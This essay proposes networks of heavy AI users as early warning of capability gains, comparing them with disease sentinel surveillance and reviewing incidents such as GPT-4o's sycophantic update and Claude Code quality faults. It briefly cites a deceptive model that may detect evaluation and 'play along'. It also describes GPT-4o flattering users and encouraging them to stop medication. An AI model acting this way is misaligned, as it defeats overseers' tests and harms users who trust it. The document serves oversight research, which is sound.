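# Networks of heavy users as early warning of dangerous gains in AI capability

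## What is a sentinel network, and why might AI models need one?

Sentinel surveillance monitors disease through a small group of doctors, clinics or laboratories, chosen in advance, that report every case they see of certain conditions. Health authorities use those reports to estimate what is happening in a much larger population. *Substandard and Falsified Medicines* recounts that designated physicians in Massachusetts began sending in weekly reports of disease as early as 1874.

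A sentinel user network would apply the same method to artificial intelligence. Its members would be heavy users, meaning people who work with an AI model for many hours a week on demanding tasks, and they would report on a regular schedule. They would look for capability gains and behaviour shifts. In a capability gain, a model becomes able to do something it could not do before, or could not do reliably. In a behaviour shift, a released model's tendencies change, whether or not its abilities do. The hope is that members would notice an unexpected and dangerous change in a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) before the damage made it obvious.

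### How sentinel surveillance works

France's Réseau Sentinelles has been running since 1984. Its annual report, *Bilan d'activité 2025*, lists 1,157 general practitioners on 1 January 2026, or 2.1% of those in private practice in mainland France, along with 127 paediatricians. The share has changed little since January 2012, when the network had 1,313 general practitioners, or 2.2%, according to *Les médecins sentinelles sensiblement plus nombreux* in Le Quotidien du Médecin.

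The doctors are general practitioners who volunteer without pay. Each week the network asks them to report every patient they have seen with any of nine conditions, including acute respiratory infection, mumps, chickenpox and Lyme disease, each of which has a written definition. A doctor who has seen no mumps must enter a zero, which shows that a known doctor looked for cases over a known period and found none. A blank could also mean that the doctor was on holiday. Because every report gives the period it covers, the network's statisticians know how much observation each week's count is based on, and can estimate the rate of cases for the country and for each region.

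Clinical reports like these are quick, but symptoms alone don't identify the virus. From late September to mid-April, some of the doctors therefore swab a sample of their patients with respiratory infections, and laboratories test the swabs for influenza, SARS-CoV-2 and other viruses. A bedbug study by the same network suggests how much checking reported cases can change a count. After heavy media coverage of bedbugs in the autumn of 2023, 219 general practitioners in the network spent thirteen months recording every patient with signs of an infestation. Of the 130 patients they recorded, 57 supplied photographs good enough to classify, and experts judged 16 of those 57 unlikely to be bedbug cases.

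Other kinds of surveillance differ from this one in who reports and in what prompts the report. Beauté, Ciancio and Panagiotopoulos (2020), in *Infectious disease surveillance system descriptors*, treat these as separate questions. What they call "comprehensive" surveillance requires every provider in an area to report, while a sentinel design uses a subset. Under either design, the authority may wait passively for reports or regularly contact providers to ask for them. Active case-finding is a separate practice in which health workers look for infected people themselves, for instance by tracing the contacts of a known patient.

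The number of cases recorded depends heavily on how hard people look for them. *The impact of diarrhoea measurement methods for under 5s*, a review of studies from low- and middle-income countries, compared surveys of whole communities with counts of visits to health facilities. Rates from the facility counts were 97% lower, although the comparison was indirect because no study had run both methods side by side. In 2017 the United Kingdom reported more than half of all chlamydia cases in the European Union and its close neighbours, which Beauté and colleagues said was probably due to a screening programme for young people in England.

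For AI, passive reporting means collecting whatever users choose to send in or post, such as complaints on social media. It has no fixed panel and no known denominator (the amount of use that produced the reports). The AI counterpart of active case-finding is a team of testers who probe a model for one particular dangerous ability.

Sentinel networks can be late to warn of a new disease. The surveillance chapter of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006), a World Bank handbook, rates them as excellent for detecting large problems but cautions that they may miss rare events such as the first appearance of a new disease, which could happen anywhere. In France, 303 of roughly 55,000 general practitioners took part in an average week of 2025. If the first ten patients with a new disease each went to a general practitioner picked at random, the chance that at least one would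 see a participating doctor is about 5%.

### How public health judges a surveillance system

*Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues, 2001) defines the nine standard attributes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses to evaluate such systems. Six of them matter most for a network of AI users.

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system detects, and positive predictive value is the share of reported cases that turn out to be real. Suppose a region has 200 cases of measles in a year, and its doctors report 120 suspected cases, of which 80 prove to be measles. Sensitivity is 80/200, or 40%, and positive predictive value is 80/120, or 67%.

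Both measures also apply to whole outbreaks, which is the level that matters for early warning. If ten real outbreaks occur in ten years and a system raises 16 alarms, eight of them correct, its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 50%. Its specificity, the share of uneventful periods in which no alarm sounds, is above 98%, because it raised only eight false alarms in some 510 quiet weeks. Half its alarms are still false because real outbreaks are so much rarer than quiet weeks.

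German and colleagues point out that a system with low sensitivity, even one that misses most cases, can still follow a trend if it misses about the same share every week. But if publicity makes doctors twice as likely to report a case, reports double, just as they could in an epidemic, and investigators often begin by ruling out such artefacts. A system that collected reports from AI users would have the same problem around each big model launch, when users are looking for something new.

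Representativeness is how closely the reports match what is happening in the whole population. A 2014 comparison found that the French sentinels resembled their colleagues in age and type of practice but were more often men, worked more often in the south-east and saw slightly more patients. In 2025, 4.3% of general practitioners in Corsica took part, compared with 0.5% in Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur, so the same outbreak would add more than eight times as many reported cases to a raw national total if it occurred in Corsica.

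Timeliness is how quickly information moves through the system until someone can act on it. German and colleagues cite a study of *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes dysentery, in which the typical case reached health officials 11 days after symptoms began. By then the patient could have infected others, who could have infected more people. CDC has since supplemented the guidelines with a framework for outbreak detection, which covers both timeliness and the balance between missed outbreaks and false alarms.

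Acceptability is people's willingness to join and keep taking part. Of the 1,157 general practitioners in the French network, 531 (46%) sent in at least one report in 2025, and the weekly average was 303 (26%). Stability means that the system works without failure and is available when needed. A system that is down for five weeks of the year is available 90% of the time, but it could still miss an outbreak in those five weeks. A small panel can also be unstable without any breakdown. In Corsica, the number of doctors reporting in a given week of 2025 ranged from 2 to 11.

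These attributes trade off against one another. Efforts to catch more cases tend to produce more false positives, and they do not always speed up detection. In one study that German and colleagues cite, health departments that actively solicited reports found more cases than those that waited for them, but no sooner.

### From patients to AI models

Most parts of a disease network have a plausible counterpart in a network of AI users.

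| Part | Réseau Sentinelles | Sentinel user network |
|---|---|---|
| Site | A doctor's practice | A heavy user |
| Population | Patients of all general practitioners in mainland France | Everyone who uses the model |
| Case | A patient who fits a written definition | A capability gain or behaviour shift that fits a written definition |
| Zero report | "0" for each condition not seen | "Nothing unusual" for the week |
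| Denominator | Doctors reporting, and the period each covers | Members reporting, and the hours or tasks each gives the model |
| Confirmatory test | Laboratory analysis of a swab | A targeted evaluation, that is, a set of tasks built to check for the suspected change |

Existing collections of AI incidents mostly lack a denominator, a measure of how much the AI was used. A rising count of incidents can mean more harm per use, more use, or more reporting, and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, argue that without further data nobody can tell which. For self-driving cars they could divide by miles driven, because California collects that figure. For deepfakes they had to rely on the number of stars that users had given to eight software projects on GitHub. Their self-driving incidents came from media reports and entered the record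 after a mean delay of 170 days. With a recruited panel, researchers would know the denominator from the start.

The comparison with infectious disease is weakest on the value of an early alarm. Infections spread from person to person, so if cases double every three days and an alarm comes a week sooner, about a fifth as many people are infected when it comes, and the rest can still take precautions. When a developer replaces the model on its servers, all its users may have the new version the same day. An alarm that comes a week sooner then shortens exposure by one week, whenever it comes, and no unexposed users are left to warn. A closer parallel is a bad batch of medicine already on every pharmacy shelf, and *Substandard and Falsified Medicines* proposes sentinel surveillance for that problem. An alarm can still give people time to respond if it comes after a model gains an ability but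 before somebody uses that ability to do harm.

Some gains do spread from user to user, however. One user finds that a model performs far better with a certain prompt, or with a certain program wrapped around it, and others copy the technique. This is much more like contagion, so people who pick up new techniques early would make good sentinels for it. Sentinels can also help during a staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, because the first group to get a model can warn the rest.

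A new AI capability can be harder to detect than a disease because it stays hidden until someone gives the model a task that calls for it, whereas a patient has influenza whoever examines him. But a single demonstration that others can reproduce is enough to prove that the model has the capability, without any estimate of a rate. The poor odds of catching a new disease through a few hundred doctors therefore do not apply directly to a panel of AI users. All the members may be using the same model, so detection depends on whether any of them tries the right task. Behaviour shifts are more like disease in this respect, because detecting them means detecting a change in a rate. Noticing that a model flatters its users a little more often than last month takes many observations and a record of what was normal.

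Sentinel doctors have a definition of mumps to report against, but nobody can write an exact definition of a capability that nobody expects. Public health partly solves this problem with syndromic surveillance, which counts symptoms such as "rash illness" without waiting for a diagnosis. This is cheap and fast, but vague. According to the World Bank handbook, a rash may be mild rubella or the start of a haemorrhagic fever, and a fall in one disease can mask a rise in another with the same symptoms. A user's report that "the model did something I did not think it could do" is of this type, and most of its value would depend on the confirmatory test that followed.

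### What testing before release can miss

Developers test their models before release, and so do some governments. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' average success on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%, and performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Testers can evidently track a gain when they know which ability to measure. The reason to listen to users as well is that they may notice gains that nobody thought to measure or that no test brought out.

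Part of the problem is that rare behavior may not appear until after a model is released. If a model does something alarming in one conversation out of 100,000, a team that runs 10,000 test conversations has roughly a 90% chance of missing it. Once the model is public and has a million conversations a day, the behavior will occur about ten times a day.

Testers also cover a limited range of tasks. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) observed that a model has too many possible uses to assess them all, and that some risks exist only outside the laboratory, where the model interacts with other systems or meets inventive criminals. Even on the right task, testers may miss a capability because they lack a technique that someone else will find later. O'Brien and colleagues added that a deceptive model might infer that it was being evaluated and "play along" until the test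 was over.

Finally, AI systems change after they are tested. Researchers find ways to give an existing model tools, or to let it act as an agent that plans and carries out long tasks. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) notes that such combinations can expand the model's capabilities unpredictably. Developers also issue updates, including silent ones that alter a system's behaviour without public disclosure. If nobody tests an update, the only test results are for an earlier version of the system.

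### Proposals to collect reports from users

O'Brien and colleagues made their observations in an early plan for what a developer should do when a model proves dangerous after release. They borrowed from incident response in cybersecurity. A developer would prepare, monitor, act and follow up, with possible actions ranging from blocking particular users to withdrawing the model. To monitor the model, the developer would use repeated evaluations, automatic checks of its inputs and outputs, news reports and "real-time user reports", which developers could encourage by putting a reporting tool on the page where customers manage their access. The plan works only where the developer keeps control of access, because nobody can recall a model once anyone can download it.

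They illustrated the plan with an invented case that shows, perhaps unintentionally, what a sentinel would be for. A company lets its customers send more prompts per hour. People who have been experimenting with autonomous agents find that their tools, which used to stall for most of each hour, now work, and agents spread widely. The company learns of the danger only later, when journalists reveal that one group has used such agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country. No one had arranged to ask the experimenters, who had known about the jump in capability from the beginning.

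Later proposals put more weight on the reports themselves. Stein and colleagues wanted governments to link incident records to data on how much people use AI systems and for what, which would make it possible to calculate incident rates. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, made the reporting of adverse events after release one of their eight principles. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) makes a related proposal to use records of experts' work with AI systems to judge the risk of individual outputs. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) urges anyone who meets anomalous behaviour to report it through channels such as the Loss of Control Observatory.

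Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. They start from the public complaints about a sycophantic update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in April 2025. They define aggregated individual reporting as having three components. People who interact with a particular AI system, or are affected by it, report specific experiences they find problematic. An administrator, who may be the developer, a customer or an outside body, combines the reports over time into an evaluation of the system. Certain results of that evaluation lead to action, such as a return to the previous version. They model this on the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination, in which one report proves little but an unusual number of similar ones starts an investigation. They want a purpose-built channel because social media favours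 problems that make good posts, so a serious flaw that affects few people, or is dull to read about, may never spread. To their knowledge, no public mechanism of this kind was in mainstream use for AI in June 2026.

Aggregated individual reporting still differs from a sentinel network. It is open to everyone affected, but people report only when something seems wrong, not to confirm that they have noticed nothing. If reports stop, the administrator cannot easily tell whether the problem has gone away or users have lost interest. A sentinel panel covers fewer people in order to make that distinction possible. The two could well run together, much as health authorities combine notifications from all doctors with closer monitoring by a few.

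A brief search in December 2026 found no recruited sentinel user network for AI, though it did not cover panels that developers may run for themselves. The nearest thing to one is Frontier Watch. Q16 PBC, the company behind it, used *Volunteer for an independent quarterly assessment of frontier AI capability* to recruit volunteer panelists from outside the laboratories under assessment, who would fill in a short questionnaire each quarter, and "scouts", who would collect papers, incidents and demonstrations between rounds. It planned the first full cycle for October 2026. The panelists give expert judgments on the state of AI and do not report cases from their own measured use of a model. Evidence on whether a sentinel user network would work therefore has to come from complaints that users posted unprompted, programs that monitor public posts, automated tests, and the long record of disease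 surveillance.

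## Have users caught changes that developers' own tests missed?

Users have several times complained about real faults in AI products that had passed the developer's tests, as the developers have acknowledged. In three episodes the company later published an account with dates. OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Anthropic let several bugs into the service behind its Claude models that August, and in March and April 2026 it weakened Claude Code, its programming tool. The evidence in all three episodes is passive reporting. Each time the product got worse or behaved differently, and users did not discover a new ability.

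### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and by Friday everyone had it. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. Users posted examples online, and Dai and colleagues describe some in which the model encouraged people to stop taking their medication or agreed with conspiracy theories.

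OpenAI watched the feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday to act. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The first fix came about three days after the release began, and 500 million people used the product each week.

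OpenAI's staff gave more than one explanation. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, who pointed to a system message with unintended effects. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave the fullest account. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers on several measures, called reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

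OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. No evaluation before release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand. They said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI trusted its figures over these impressions and released the update, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

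Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, thought this was OpenAI's biggest mistake. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, was less critical, arguing that models often behave oddly during development, that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad, and that the company had perhaps hundreds of other signals to weigh against a hunch.

Users both contributed to the fault and exposed it. Their clicks helped train it into the model, and the responses of users in the A/B test helped the update pass review. Other users exposed the fault by describing in their own words what the model had done, often with the conversation attached. A panel of heavy users who only rated answers could easily have approved the update as well.

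OpenAI promised to let such impressions block future releases, even when the A/B results look good. For some releases, it also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase, similar to a recruited panel, in which interested users would give direct feedback before launch.

### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

In early August 2025, some users of Claude began to report worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company had trouble telling these reports from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its engineers found three separate faults in the infrastructure that serves the models. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page, and from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*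 (2025) and FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues* (2025).

| Fault | Began | Models | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September; later on Google's cloud (16 September) and Amazon's (18 September) |
| Misconfigured servers corrupted the output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet |
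| A compiler error upset the step that picks out the likeliest next words | 26 August | Haiku 3.5, Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus |

The routing fault affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change to the way Anthropic spread its load sent many more short requests to servers set up for very long ones. In the worst hour of 31 August, 16% of all requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers.

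Anthropic acknowledged the problems in stages. By 30 August, as Willison noted, it had admitted to 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1. On 9 September it announced that it had fixed two further bugs and was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. It published the full postmortem on 17 September, six weeks after the routing fault began.

Anthropic conceded that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison 2025, *Anthropic*). One reason was that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a test that checks only whether it finished the task will record a pass, while a person watching the work may notice the mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers may look at conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the exchanges that had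 gone wrong. A user's report therefore both alerted engineers to a problem and gave them an example they were allowed to read.

The reports were still confusing, because each bug produced different symptoms, on different hardware and at different rates. The routing fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests made to Claude through Google's Vertex AI between 27 August and 16 September, according to lines that readers quoted from *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). A panel made up only of Vertex customers would therefore have noticed nothing.

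It is uncertain when users first caught these bugs. The complaints and the routing fault both date from early August, but the fault then affected only a small percentage of requests to one model, and some people complain about Claude in any month, so nobody can now say how many of the early reports were about the bug. The evidence is much better for late August, when reports rose along with the faults. Anthropic later said that detailed user reports had helped it identify and isolate the faults.

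### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Something similar happened with Claude Code half a year later. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced the complaints to three changes in the product. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

| Change | Shipped | Effect | Undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | 7 April |
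| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | 10 April |
| Limits on the length of messages | 16 April | Worse code | 20 April |

Users began complaining soon after the 4 March change, and Anthropic started investigating their reports early that month. Again it found them hard to distinguish from normal variation, and at first neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problem. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed a long statistical complaint on GitHub. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied within days, posting as bcherny. He attributed the change she described mainly to two new default settings, which users could reverse. On 10 April, Anthropic fixed the bug that deleted reasoning. The next day, another employee said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims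 in circulation, according to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026).

The full explanation came seven weeks after the first change, and the delay did harm. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reported that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users felt "gaslit" and cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic denied that it had been less than open. Users who cancel also stop reporting problems, and losing the heaviest users matters most because they have the most to report.

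Anthropic's tests performed differently on each change. They did detect the effect of lowering effort, the setting that controls how long the model reasons before it answers. At medium effort, the evaluations showed "slightly lower intelligence" but much faster replies. The company judged this a good tradeoff and told users about it in an on-screen message. Users disagreed, so their complaints corrected the company's judgment about what mattered to them rather than a gap in its tests.

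The deletion bug is a much clearer case of a fault that tests missed. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead it did so at every later turn, and the model lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several layers of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. It affected only sessions that had been idle that long, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Even after receiving complaints, engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

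The length limits in Claude's system prompt were 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no harm. During the investigation, however, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. This test found the fault four days after release, but Anthropic ran it because users had been complaining since March. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concluded that internal testing had caught none of the three problems, which slightly understates what the tests found.

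Anthropic gave the main credit to people who had used the tool's feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. In one exchange, a user sent in the identifiers of five sessions, which let bcherny read the transcripts. He found that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number and a list of software packages. On turns with deep reasoning, its answers were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how long to reason, and passed the matter to the team responsible for the model. Adaptive thinking is not among the three causes that Anthropic later published, so that list may be incomplete.

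### Users who kept records

Laurenzo's complaint drew on a single heavy user's logs and is the closest thing in these episodes to a sentinel with a baseline. The version published by benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covers 6,852 Claude Code sessions between 30 January and 1 April 2026, with 234,760 tool calls (occasions when the model read a file, edited one or ran a command). Claude itself produced the analysis from the logs.

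The main measure was how many files the model read for each file it edited, on the reasoning that a careful programmer looks around before changing anything. The model read 6.6 files per edit during the baseline period, from 30 January to 12 February. This fell to 2.8 from 13 February to 7 March and to 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The user interrupted the model 0.9, 1.9 and 5.9 times per thousand tool calls over the same three periods.

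The user had written a small program that detected phrases such as "should I continue?" and "good stopping point" and forced the model to carry on. It first did this on 8 March, 25 days before the complaint reached GitHub, and had done it 173 times by 25 March. benvanik proposed that Anthropic monitor this kind of signal across its users, as a "canary" that would give warning before anyone filed a bug report.

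It has serious weaknesses as a measurement. The baseline was unstable. The weekly figure fell from 21.8 reads per edit to 5.2 in two weeks, so the steepest drop came during the period that was supposed to represent normal. The user's habits also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in early March, spread over ten projects. And because the user added each phrase to the alarm after an incident, its count of zero for the earlier weeks may reflect when the program was written more than how the model behaved.

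The timing only partly fits Anthropic's account, because the decline in the logs starts in mid-February, before any of the three changes. Cherny attributed the decline in those weeks to adaptive thinking, which had become the default on 9 February. He rejected the complaint's central argument, that quality fell as Anthropic began to hide the model's reasoning, because that change affected only the display. So this user was probably right that the tool had changed but wrong about at least part of the reason. Many others made a similar mistake in both Claude episodes when they accused Anthropic of quietly serving a weaker model to save computing power. The company has always denied this, and the faults it found were of other kinds.

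Other users' measurements disagreed widely. The head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode, another security firm, found that Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its test tasks, almost the same as the 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. *Claude Quality Degradation in 2025*, based on running Claude Code on the same everyday programming tasks for some time, found a real deterioration, though not where most people were complaining of one.

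Independent trackers avoid some of these difficulties by giving the model the same tasks every day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes one that runs 50 programming tasks a day in the version of Claude Code that customers use. The tracker can't detect small changes from one day's results, because with only 50 tasks the success rate has to move by about 13.8 percentage points to count as more than chance. This threshold falls to 4.8 points with a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points with 1,400.

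These margins shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tasks, so detecting a drop of three points, about the size that Anthropic found, would take about 800 tasks. Running that many would take 16 days, and the limits on length lasted four days. The deletion bug would probably never have appeared on such a tracker, because a benchmark task that runs straight through does not sit idle for an hour. A user who returned to the same session after lunch would trigger it.

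### Why some faults took days and others weeks

OpenAI acted within three days of releasing its update. Anthropic took 30 days to fix the routing fault on its own service, 34 days to reverse the lower effort setting and 15 days to fix the deletion bug. Differences between the faults explain much of the gap, though the companies may also differ in how closely they listen to users.

Sycophancy appeared to affect all users at once and in the same way. One conversation was enough to show it, and the results were often funny or alarming. As Dai and colleagues observe, enough people posted about it for OpenAI to notice. The Claude faults were harder to show. A screenshot of mediocre code is weak evidence of a fault, because the model writes some mediocre code even when it is working properly. The faults also overlapped in time and reached different users on different dates, so two people comparing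 notes could be describing separate bugs, or one of them might not have encountered a bug at all. In 2026 Anthropic said the combined effect had looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

Having more users does not by itself make a fault easier to distinguish from ordinary disappointment. If a fault affects 1% of sessions and ordinary disappointment affects 5%, most complaints will be about something other than the fault, however many people complain. Sorting the reports by product, version, date and type of task helps, but social media posts rarely include all of these details.

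Automation also makes changes harder for users to notice. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality is obvious to someone working alongside the model but stays hidden in an automated pipeline until several tasks later. Heavy users who leave Claude running for hours at a time use it a great deal but watch little of its work.

### Complaints that came to nothing

All three episodes are well documented because the complaints proved right. A company has little reason to publish a timeline if it investigates and finds nothing, and it has nothing to publish if it never investigates. This selection makes users look more reliable than they may be. If there were four waves of complaint in this period, three confirmed cases would give a positive predictive value of 75%, but if there were forty, it would be under 8%. Nobody appears to have published how many there were.

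The only evidence is impressions and single cases. When Anthropic admitted the Opus fault in August 2025, Willison thought it notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions one possible reason, which is that people get used to what first impressed them, expect more, and start to notice flaws that were there all along. The next section considers the larger question of whether users can judge a model's abilities at all. Many complaints have no known outcome. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users describe similar trouble and are asked for session identifiers. One user later writes of being unable to tell whether the problem has been fixed.

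At least one alarm in the spring of 2026 was largely false. On 12 April the operators of BridgeBench, a test of how often models make things up, announced that the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. Their post, which called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model, spread widely. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, then pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the tasks common to both runs, the score had fallen by about two points, which could easily be noise. By Anthropic's dates, none of the three known faults was active between the fix of 10 April and the change of 16 April, though public anger was still growing that week.

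OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex, its programming tool, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), published on 31 October, reported that the Codex team had found no large issue to explain a consistent decline. The team believed that users were seeing a mixture of gradual shifts in behaviour and several smaller faults, which it had begun to fix. The complaints were therefore neither clearly founded nor clearly unfounded, and many others might look the same if anyone examined them as closely.

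A fault can also remain after a developer has investigated. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026) describes a fault in the way Codex ran other programs. OpenAI shipped it on 1 October 2025, a month before its investigating team reported. johnzfitch filed the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the fault shipped, with benchmarks and steps to reproduce it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

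## Can users recognise a dangerous gain in capability?

In the episodes of 2025 and 2026, users noticed that familiar work had started to go wrong. A capability gain is harder to notice. Somebody has to give the model a task that earlier models failed, see it succeed, and know enough about those failures to realise that the success is new. If the gain is dangerous, somebody also has to see what harm it could do. Outside users have found abilities that no developer had announced, sometimes within a day of a model's release. Nobody had recruited these users, so their findings are again passive reporting, and many other abilities probably went unnoticed.

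### Abilities that users found

On 18 September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model meant for writing ordinary English. The same day, Slatton (2023), a programmer, posted that it played chess at about 1800 Elo, the level of a strong club player. It beat the chess program Stockfish at a setting rated 1700 and played respectably but lost at one rated 2000. Other users soon repeated the result. One of them ran 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and found that 99.7% of the model's 8,000 moves were legal.

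By Friday, Carlini had connected the model to a public chess site and tested it on puzzles from real games (*Playing chess with large language models*, 2023). It did only half as well when he gave it the same positions with an implausible history of moves. So within a week of release, the public knew about the ability and something about its limits.

Slatton was well placed to notice because he had tried the same thing with GPT-4, failed, and published the failure, which gave him a rough baseline. The discovery was less surprising inside OpenAI, where Boris Power worked. Power had already put GPT-4's rating at around 1800 in a reply on social media, adding that he didn't think anything had been published. Slatton believed him only after seeing the new model play.

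The next case involved an ability with an obvious harmful use. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that could reason about images, and within days people were uploading photographs and asking where they were taken. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* (2025) described the trend that week and warned that the ability could help people expose where a stranger lives. OpenAI had announced the new image functions but had not explicitly mentioned locating photographs, according to heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely*.

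Later that month the journalist Kelsey Piper showed that o3 could identify a beach in Monterey, California, from a picture of sand, sea and a kite. *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, followed up with six pictures stripped of hidden data that might reveal their location. The model correctly identified Nepal as the location of a pile of rocks and placed a featureless plain within about 110 miles of the right spot. It failed on a student's bedroom, a close-up of a lawn and a house in Michigan. Only its fourth guess for a patch of brown water was the correct one, the Mekong.

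It is less certain that this was a gain than that the ability was real. Tom's Hardware reported TechCrunch's finding that GPT-4o, an older model, gave the same correct answer as o3 "more often than not". If so, users had mostly discovered something that had been possible for months. A year later, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, Goedecke ran the experiment that nobody had run at the time. He gave o3 200 photographs, once with a one-line request and once with the long instructions Piper had developed, which many people had credited for the results. He also tested two newer models.

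| Model and prompt | Median error | Within 25 km | Within 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, simple request | 83 km | 58 of 200 | 109 of 200 |
| o3, Piper's instructions | 102 km | 59 of 200 | 99 of 200 |
| GPT-5.4, simple request | 163 km | 26 of 200 | 74 of 200 |
| GPT-5.5, simple request | 157 km | 39 of 200 | 77 of 200 |

The users were right that o3 was good at this, but probably wrong about why. The difference in results between the two prompts is small enough to be chance, and a large benefit would have shown up in 200 photographs. Goedecke did not test GPT-4o, so his figures don't show how much of the ability was new. He also writes that o3 had been out for two weeks before anyone noticed the skill, but the dates in Tom's Hardware contradict this.

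Programmers' reports from the winter of 2025–26 concern a much broader gain, and they came more slowly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, within days of new models from OpenAI and Google. Willison's headline that day, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025), did not suggest a turning point. On 4 January he wrote that the latest models had crossed "an invisible capability line", beyond which much harder programming problems became solvable. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, had said of AI agents in October that "they just don't work". According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026), he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December.

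Many others followed, and Willison collected some of their accounts in *15 posts tagged "november-2025-inflection"*. These differ slightly on the date. Karpathy wrote in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December", while the writer Paul Ford remembered Claude Code getting much better in November. Fowler (2026) pointed out in *November Inflection* that the Christmas break had given busy people a couple of weeks to try the new models. So the timing of the reports depended partly on when programmers had time off. A network that asked its members to spend an hour with each new model in its first week might have gathered the same opinions by early December.

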